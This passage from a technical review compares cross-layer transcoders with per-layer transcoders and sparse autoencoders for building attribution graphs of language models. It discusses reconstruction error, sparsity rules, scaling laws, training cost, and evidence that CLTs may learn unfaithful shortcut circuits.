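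The lead may not carry over to other kinds of model. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) compared CLTs with per-layer transcoders in ViT-B/32, an image classifier. CLTs matched or slightly beat per-layer transcoders when replacing MLP outputs only at the token that summarises the image, and the two were comparable when replacing them at every token. Both stayed close to the original model's accuracy when they replaced outputs only in late layers, but lost accuracy when they replaced them in all layers and at all tokens.

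Skip transcoders had lower error than SAEs and plain transcoders in single-layer tests, so they seemed like an alternative to CLTs that would need less compute. On GPT-2, Lindsey and colleagues again found that the skip map reduced error at a given L0, but it didn't improve the replacement score, and it made the score worse except at very high sparsity.

Their explanation is that the skip map passes on errors from earlier layers. Reconstruction error counts everything the map gets right, including what it computes from those errors, while the replacement score counts only the part that comes from earlier features. On Llama 3.2 1B, skip transcoders also had a lower replacement score at a given error, but they reduced error enough to come out ahead of plain per-layer transcoders overall, though still behind CLTs.

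McDougall and colleagues provide some further evidence for skip maps. They trained CLTs on the two smallest Gemma 3 models (270 million and 1 billion parameters), with about 256,000 and 512,000 features and target L0 values of 50 and 150. Skip maps lowered the CLTs' error at a given L0. On one prompt, CLTs needed fewer features than per-layer transcoders to account for a given share of the influence on the output, and skip maps reduced the number for both. A comparison on one prompt isn't enough to resolve the disagreement with the GPT-2 results, especially since counting features is a different test from measuring how much influence comes from errors.

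Lindsey and colleagues also fine-tuned a set of skip transcoders on GPT-2, with all of them in place at once, to reduce the KL divergence from the original model's predictions. The divergence fell from 0.33 to 0.20, while the average reconstruction error barely changed, rising from 22.6% to 23%. Yet the attribution graphs got slightly worse, with the replacement score falling from 0.723 to 0.705. They suggest that a heavier weight on reconstruction or a different training objective might have prevented the drop.

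L0 during training also differs from the number of features a researcher reads, because researchers prune attribution graphs before reading them. Lindsey and colleagues got the best results by training with an L0 about five to ten times higher than they wanted in the final graph and then pruning. A comparison at equal training L0 may therefore not reflect the graphs people use.

### Sharing active features between layers

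CLT results also depend on the rule for choosing which features are active. Standard TopK gives every layer the same number of active features, but some layers are much harder to reconstruct than others. Cross-Layer TopK, proposed by Zhuo and colleagues at ByteDance, ranks the features of all layers together for each token. It scores each feature by its activation multiplied by the combined length of its decoder vectors, and keeps the 360 with the highest scores.

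The table adds graph scores, averaged over 100 prompts, to their comparison of sparsity rules on Qwen3-8B-Base. L0 is summed over all 36 layers.

| Sparsity rule | L0 | Reconstruction error | Replacement score | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.17% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| TopK within each layer | 360 | 27.64% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 289 | 29.04% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
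| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.07% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

Cross-Layer TopK has the lowest error and the best graph scores. Its error is only about half a point lower than ordinary TopK's, but its replacement score is 0.04 higher. The rankings by error and by replacement score differ, since JumpReLU has the worst error but the second-best replacement score, which Zhuo and colleagues attribute to its larger number of active features.

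All four are CLTs, so the table doesn't compare CLTs with per-layer transcoders or SAEs on this model. Its scores also aren't comparable with those from other papers. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open-source training library, reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of 0.95 for CLTs on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, but those models have far fewer layers.

### How much width helps

Because TopK fixes L0, it allows a cleaner test of width than Anthropic's runs. Zhuo and colleagues trained CLTs with 8,192 to 32,768 features per layer, keeping the average number of active features per layer at ten. They then fixed the width at 32,768 and varied the number of active features from five to 20 per layer. With $m$ for width per layer and $k$ for active features per layer, they found

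$$\text{error}\propto m^{-0.16}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\text{error}\propto k^{-0.13}$$

Doubling the width reduces the error by about 11%, and doubling the number of active features reduces it by about 9%. These are relative reductions, so one doubling of width would lower an error from 27% to about 24%.

Halving the error by widening the dictionary alone would take $2^{1/0.16}$, or about 76, times as many features. For the Qwen CLT, that means 2.5 million features per layer and 90 million in total. Halving it by increasing only the number of active features would take about 207 times as many, or some 75,000 per token, which would no longer be sparse. Both figures are extrapolated from measurements that span only a fourfold range.

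The fit may also understate how much width helps, because all the CLTs trained on 3.2 billion tokens regardless of width. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens an SAE needs to converge grows roughly as width to the power 0.6. If CLTs behave similarly, the widest one needed more than twice as many tokens as the narrowest. Zhuo and colleagues say they chose 3.2 billion because the error had levelled off by then.

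Scaling laws for SAEs suggest a more serious problem, which is that the error may have a floor. Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-4, five sixths of the way through the model, and fitted the error as a function of total width $n$ and active features $k$:

$$L(n,k)=e^{-0.50+0.26\ln k}\;n^{-(0.017+0.042\ln k)}+e^{-1.32-0.085\ln k}$$

The last term doesn't depend on width, so it sets a floor on the error. At $k=50$ the floor is about 0.19, so on this fit no SAE with 50 active features gets below 19% error, however wide it is. The rest of the error falls as width to the power −0.18. An SAE with 32,768 features would have an error of about 45%, and halving that would take about 100,000 times as many features, compared with 46 times as many if there were no floor. Gao and colleagues trained nothing close to that size, but the difference shows how strongly such estimates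 depend on the floor, which Zhuo and colleagues' power law leaves out.

The CLT's width exponent of 0.16 is similar to the SAE's, but which is larger depends on how one counts the CLT's active features. The SAE formula gives an exponent of 0.11 at $k=10$, the number of features active at each layer of the CLT, and 0.24 at $k=185$, the average number that would contribute to each MLP output if every layer had ten active features. The models and targets also differ, so these studies don't show whether CLTs or SAEs gain more from extra width.

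SAE exponents also vary within a single model. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) fitted separate scaling laws for every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using 844 published residual-stream SAEs. The width exponent was high near the input, lower in the middle layers and highest about five sixths of the way through the model, where it came within about 0.03 of Gao and colleagues' value. Training budgets differed with width in these SAEs, so the exponents again combine the effects of width and training budget.

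Zaher and colleagues link the differences to the shape of the data. Activations often lie near a curved surface, which a sum of a few fixed vectors can only approximate. In experiments on 150 artificial surfaces, the surface's number of dimensions mainly determined how fast SAEs improved with width, and its curvature mainly determined the error remaining at the largest width. If MLP outputs behave the same way, adding features equally at every layer would help some layers much more than others, and an exponent averaged across layers would hide the difference.

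### The cost of a wider CLT

Each CLT feature writes to its own layer and every later one, so a model with $L$ layers needs $L(L+1)/2$ decoder matrices, compared with $L$ for per-layer transcoders. For 36 layers, that is 666 instead of 36.

Qwen3-8B has a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, so each encoder or decoder matrix in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with 32,768 features per layer has about 134 million entries. The decoders have 89 billion parameters in total and the encoders another 5 billion, which makes the CLT more than eleven times the size of the model it describes. A CLT 76 times wider would have about 7 trillion parameters.

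Only active features contribute to the output, so software can skip the decoder vectors of inactive ones. Zhuo and colleagues used this to cut a training step on 128 GPUs from 1.03 to 0.36 seconds. Skipping these vectors doesn't reduce the number of stored parameters. Lindsey and colleagues tried to save memory with incremental CLTs, which share the decoder vectors that write to a given layer. Incremental CLTs did about as well as per-layer transcoders with the same number of parameters, and with a skip map they did about as well as CLTs.

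Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features on Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one H100 GPU, using 1 billion tokens. For a CLT with 5 million features on Gemma 2 9B, they estimate about 3,800 hours, using 3 billion tokens. Smaller projects are feasible for academic groups. *CLT-Forge* reports training a CLT with 65,536 features per layer on Llama 3.2 1B in 17 hours on eight H100s, using 300 million tokens.

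Anthropic found that CLTs match or beat per-layer transcoders given equal training compute, without using sparse computation. Sparse computation would help CLTs more because they have more decoders. Ameisen and colleagues presume that CLTs also match or beat per-layer SAEs, which have as many parameters as per-layer transcoders, but they did not test this. They also say that per-layer transcoders can still produce useful attribution graphs for teams that find them easier to train or less compute-intensive.

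## Whether a better fit at the same sparsity shows the model's real steps

Researchers build attribution graphs to learn how a model reached an answer. They trust the graphs when the dictionary reproduces the model's activations with little error, using few active features, and people can tell what those features represent. From this, they infer that the features and their connections show how the model computes.

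Reconstruction error, L0 and automated interpretability scores test the three premises. None of these measures tests whether the conclusion follows from them, because different procedures can produce the same results. Olah gives the example of sorting algorithms, which return the same sorted list through different steps.

Mechanistic faithfulness is how closely the intermediate steps a replacement model uses to reach its outputs match those of the original model. Ameisen and colleagues measure it by making the same change inside both models and comparing the effects. They warn that even zero error on the training data would not guarantee faithfulness, since a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) could have learned a different function that agrees with the original model only on that kind of data.

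*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues more generally that matching outputs is a behavioural test, and that no such test can separate two mechanisms that always behave alike. The test for CLTs is stricter because they have to match every MLP layer's output as well as the final prediction, but they still have some freedom in how they produce each output.

### How sparsity can reward the wrong mechanism

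Olah's toy layer computes the absolute value of each entry of $x$ separately, and a transcoder normally learns the right pair of features for each entry. Olah then made one vector, $p=(1,1,1,0,0,\dots)$, appear in about 5% of the training data. The layer has no special mechanism for $p$, so a faithful transcoder would use three features, one for each nonzero entry. The trained transcoder instead learned a single feature that fires on $p$ and writes $p$, and its three ordinary features shifted to stop firing on it. The output is still right and fewer features are active, so the transcoder looks better on the usual measures even though it has memorised something the model did not.

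The difference shows when the input changes slightly. The feature $p\,\mathrm{ReLU}(p\cdot x-2)$ outputs 1, 1 and 1 when the input is $p$. If the input's first entry drops to 0.5, the layer's real output is 0.5, 1 and 1, but this feature alone outputs 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5.

This kind of mismatch shows up in the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that records how each output changes when each input changes slightly. When Olah added a penalty on the difference between the layer's Jacobian and the transcoder's, the memorised feature disappeared, although the ordinary features remained slightly inaccurate. Olah doesn't recommend forcing an exact match in real models, because superposition probably adds small terms to the Jacobian that come from other concepts sharing the same neurons.

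### What CLTs gain by merging steps

A per-layer transcoder replaces one nonlinear step at a time, which limits how far its computation can diverge from the model's. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can diverge further, because its layer 1 features can supply layer 10's output without using anything that layers 2 to 9 produced.

This freedom is useful when a model amplifies the same information at several layers. Many models have to do this because their residual stream grows at each layer, and newer information would otherwise drown out the old. Per-layer transcoders need a separate feature for each repeat. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path of length seven consisting only of Copenhagen features, which the CLT merged into features in layer 1. In their example graphs for a capital-city analogy, the average path from prompt to output had a length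 of 2.3 with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. Shorter paths are easier to read and less likely to be broken by a feature missing from the dictionary.

Ameisen and colleagues also describe a drawback of the CLT. In the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and then Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other over several layers. The CLT graph shows none of these interactions. If the original model does work this way, the CLT is unfaithful to it.

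### A two-step circuit that the CLT turns into one step

Nobody knows the true steps in that example. Lange and colleagues (2026) removed this uncertainty in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* by setting a small model's weights by hand. The model computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is +1 or −1 and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. Its first layer has four neurons and its second has one:

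$$e=\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad f=\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1),\quad g=\mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad h=\mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

$$i=\mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

If $a$ and $b$ differ, either $e$ or $f$ is 1, and if $c$ and $d$ differ, either $g$ or $h$ is 1. The second layer therefore outputs 1 only when both pairs differ.

Lange and colleagues trained per-layer transcoders and a CLT on all 16 possible inputs, and both reconstructed the model perfectly. The per-layer transcoders learned both steps, and the second one read only $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, as the real layer does. With enough pressure towards sparsity, the CLT never activated a feature in the second layer. Its eight working features, all in the first layer, formed a lookup table. Four of them each activated for one of the four input combinations that make the whole expression true, and wrote both the intermediate results and the final answer.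 The other four handled inputs for which one of the XORs is false.

Suppose $a$ and $c$ are 1, and $b$ and $d$ are −1. Then $e$, $g$ and $i$ are all 1. If a researcher erases $e$ before the second layer receives it, the model's output changes to 0. The CLT still outputs 1, because it computes $i$ directly from the inputs. A reader of its graph would wrongly conclude that the second layer doesn't depend on the first.

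The training objective encourages this shortcut. With TopK, a feature takes up one of the $k$ places whether it writes to one layer or to twenty. The penalty that Ameisen and colleagues use with JumpReLU does account for decoder size, but it measures the length of all a feature's decoder vectors joined into one. If each decoder vector has length 1, a feature that writes to nine layers has a joined length of 3, while nine separate features have lengths that add up to 9. The tanh in the penalty also levels off, so once a feature is strongly active, more decoders add almost nothing to the penalty.

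With ten XOR pairs instead of two, a lookup table with one feature for each true combination would need 1,024 features. Lange and colleagues accept that such shortcuts may be infeasible in larger problems. But the penalty applies to active features, not dictionary width, so a wider dictionary has more room for these tables without increasing L0.

### Signs of the same shortcut in language models

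If CLTs take this shortcut in real models, their early layers should have disproportionately many active features. Lange and colleagues trained a CLT and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 features per layer and an average of 12 to 15 active per layer. In the CLT, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. The per-layer transcoders had similar numbers of active features at every layer, even though they were trained jointly in the same way.

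They then compared attribution graphs for a few dozen prompts on Gemma 2 2B. In the CLT's graphs, nearly all of the positive contribution to the top prediction came from features in the first two layers. With per-layer transcoders, the contribution built up steadily with depth. This comparison is weaker because it used published dictionaries from different teams, which differ in other ways besides whether features can write across layers.

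The resulting explanations can diverge widely, as they do for one prompt from the MIT software licence. Gemma 2 2B has memorised the licence and completes "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". The per-layer graph contains one group of features that promotes words about selling and another that promotes present-tense verbs after a list of such verbs. Lange and colleagues tested the present-tense group on 20 new prompts with verb lists and 20 without. The features fired as expected on 11 of the prompts with lists and on none of those without. Suppressing them made the model predict "selling" instead of "sell", and had a similar effect on an invented licence.

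The per-layer transcoder graph includes an intermediate step with no known counterpart in the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) graph, where the important late features connect mainly to features for individual tokens in the first two layers. The CLT graph suggests pure memorisation, whereas the per-layer graph suggests general grammar with some memorisation added. The steering results support the per-layer graph but aren't conclusive. The CLT graph could be accurate for this prompt, and the intermediate step could be an artefact of the per-layer transcoders.

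### How much the shortcut matters

In an online discussion of these results, one reader cared about unfaithfulness only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, and suggested testing the toy CLT on inputs other than +1 and −1. Lange and colleagues replied that two circuits can give the same output for every input and still compute it differently, as when one multiplies by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. The test would be worth running, but matching outputs on new inputs wouldn't be enough for someone who wants to intervene in the model. Corrupting one partial sum affects the two multiplication methods differently, just as erasing $e$ affects the toy model but not its CLT.

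Another reader thought the licence example showed only that this CLT had missed one middle-layer feature. Lange and colleagues replied that the sparsity penalty systematically favours CLTs that miss such features. One prompt can't establish a general tendency. The GPT-2 result is better evidence for one, although it shows where features are active but not whether they skip real steps.

The proposed fix is to measure each decoder vector's length separately and add the lengths, so that the penalty for writing to nine layers is nine times the penalty for writing to one. A commenter who had tried something similar on Qwen 3 saw little change in how active features were spread over layers. Decoder lengths varied more, which made the tanh penalty harder to tune. This informal report gives no figures, but it suggests that the way the penalty combines decoder vectors is not the whole explanation.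 Another proposal is to let each feature write only to the next few layers, which would also greatly reduce the compute needed to train CLTs. Lange and colleagues had tested neither idea.

A larger CLT shows a milder pattern than GPT-2's. Zhuo and colleagues let their Qwen3-8B CLT distribute 360 active features freely over 36 layers:

| Layers | Active features per token |
|---|---|
| Layer 3 | 13.8 |
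| Most of layers 10–22 | 12–14 |
| Layer 16 (the peak) | 14.36 |
| Layer 36 (the last) | 0.90 |

From layer 5 to layer 27, the number of features in each layer has a correlation of 0.85 with how hard that layer is to reconstruct. This looks like a sensible allocation, and it shows that CLTs need not concentrate their features in the first layer. But the early layers get more features than their low error would suggest. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to the effect Lange and colleagues describe, in which the extra decoders of early features add little to the sparsity penalty. The last layers get very few features, although they aren't especially easy to reconstruct, because features from earlier layers supply part of their output. The feature counts can't show whether those earlier features carry information forward or bypass a step.

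### Making the same change in both models

Perturbation tests come closer to measuring faithfulness directly. In the first, Ameisen and colleagues removed every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, and recorded how the activations of later features changed in the original model. They compared these changes with the influence the graphs assign to each pair of features. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the graphs put all the effects in the right order.

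Part of this agreement may be unsurprising. With attention patterns fixed, a direct connection between two features is linear, so an experiment is "nearly forced" to confirm it. Indirect effects, where feature A activates feature B and B then activates C, are the informative cases.

Their case studies include some successes of this kind. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, its graph has separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for the 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9 while keeping the tens digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The tests are also coarse, since the researchers usually changed whole groups of features and chose the layers where the effect was largest.

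A broader test on the 18-layer model applied the same perturbation to the original model and to the local replacement model, which includes the error corrections. One layer later, the two responses pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but their directions gradually diverged over the following layers. Their sizes could also become very different, possibly because the local replacement model keeps its normalisation factors fixed.

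Wider CLTs did slightly worse on direction and clearly worse on size, even though on the 18-layer model they had lower reconstruction error at roughly the same L0. The better fit at similar sparsity therefore came with no gain in faithfulness, and perhaps a small loss.

Per-layer transcoders scored about the same as CLTs on direction. They matched the size of the response better after one layer, but in the largest dictionaries their errors then built up slightly faster. So this test doesn't show that merging layers makes CLTs less faithful overall. CLTs' shorter paths may offset some of the harm from merging by giving errors fewer steps to build up.

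### Which transcoder features match the MLP layer

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* applies the Jacobian test to real per-layer transcoders. It separates "neuron features", whose encoder and decoder closely match a single neuron in the MLP layer, from the other features. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the MLP layer's Jacobian. The similarity was also about 0.3 for the neuron features alone, but only about 0.05 for all the other features together.

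The paper also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights, and counted the features that appeared in both:

| Width | Features found in both runs | Share of all activations |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 29.6% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 21.6% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 13.7% |

As width increased, the share of features common to dictionaries trained from different random starts fell from about 30% to 2%. It should have risen if narrow dictionaries disagreed only because each had room for a different part of the true list of features. Most of the features added by widening depend on the random start, which makes it hard to argue that they are the model's own units.

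Many of these other features are still readable. For about three quarters of 1,500 two-word phrases, the paper found a transcoder feature that fires on the phrase, but almost no neurons did. The paper leaves open whether the model itself represents such features. Its Jacobian test covers only small changes in the input, and superposition could lower the scores of real features spread across many neurons.

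The paper also found that lower reconstruction error did not always mean closer predictions. When the researchers kept only the most active neurons in each MLP layer and trained a linear correction for the output, the resulting model matched the original's predictions better than transcoders did, even though its reconstruction error was much higher. Some of what transcoders reconstruct therefore has little effect on the model's predictions.

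The evidence on cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) is preliminary. In two public CLTs, the features that write most strongly to later layers tend to be the least similar to any neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93 depending on the layer and model. This could mean that some cross-layer connections have no counterpart in the model, but the same pattern would probably appear if features combined neurons from several layers.

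### Narrow features and lost geometry

A dictionary can also be faithful on each prompt and still hide the general procedure. If each prompt activates a different subset of narrow features, as with the twelve "during" prompts, one mechanism can look like several. Grouping the features by hand is slow and probably loses information. A smaller CLT has broader features but captures less of the computation.

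It can also be unclear whether narrow features reflect narrow rules in the model. Lindsey and colleagues found that, when producing a rhyme for "bent", models seem to combine features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es" with features for the rhyme itself. The model may combine several rough rules, or the transcoder may have split one rule into pieces.

Transcoders can also lose the geometry of a model's representations. Earlier work found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometric operations. Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs of addition don't recover this structure. The graphs instead contain lookup-table features, such as one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. Transcoders are trained to preserve information but not its geometry, so they can represent one continuous curve with many separate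 features.

The form of the features explains part of this. Before its threshold, a feature's activation is a sum of contributions from its inputs. If $F(x,y)$ is that sum for the problem $x+y$, then

$$F(1,4)+F(2,3)=F(1,3)+F(2,4)$$

Suppose a feature's input is the sum of a separate contribution from each number. A feature that fires whenever the answer is 5 must be above its threshold on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Its inputs for those two problems have the same total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so it must also fire on at least one of the latter. A single feature therefore can't detect a sum directly from the two numbers without an intermediate step. The model's own ReLU neurons would face the same limit, so lookup-table features may still be faithful to the model.

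Olah would call breaking a curve into many accurate pieces a failure of simplicity. It makes a model harder to understand, but it doesn't make the explanation false. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39 without showing how it adds numbers in general. To find the general method, researchers have to compare graphs from many related prompts.
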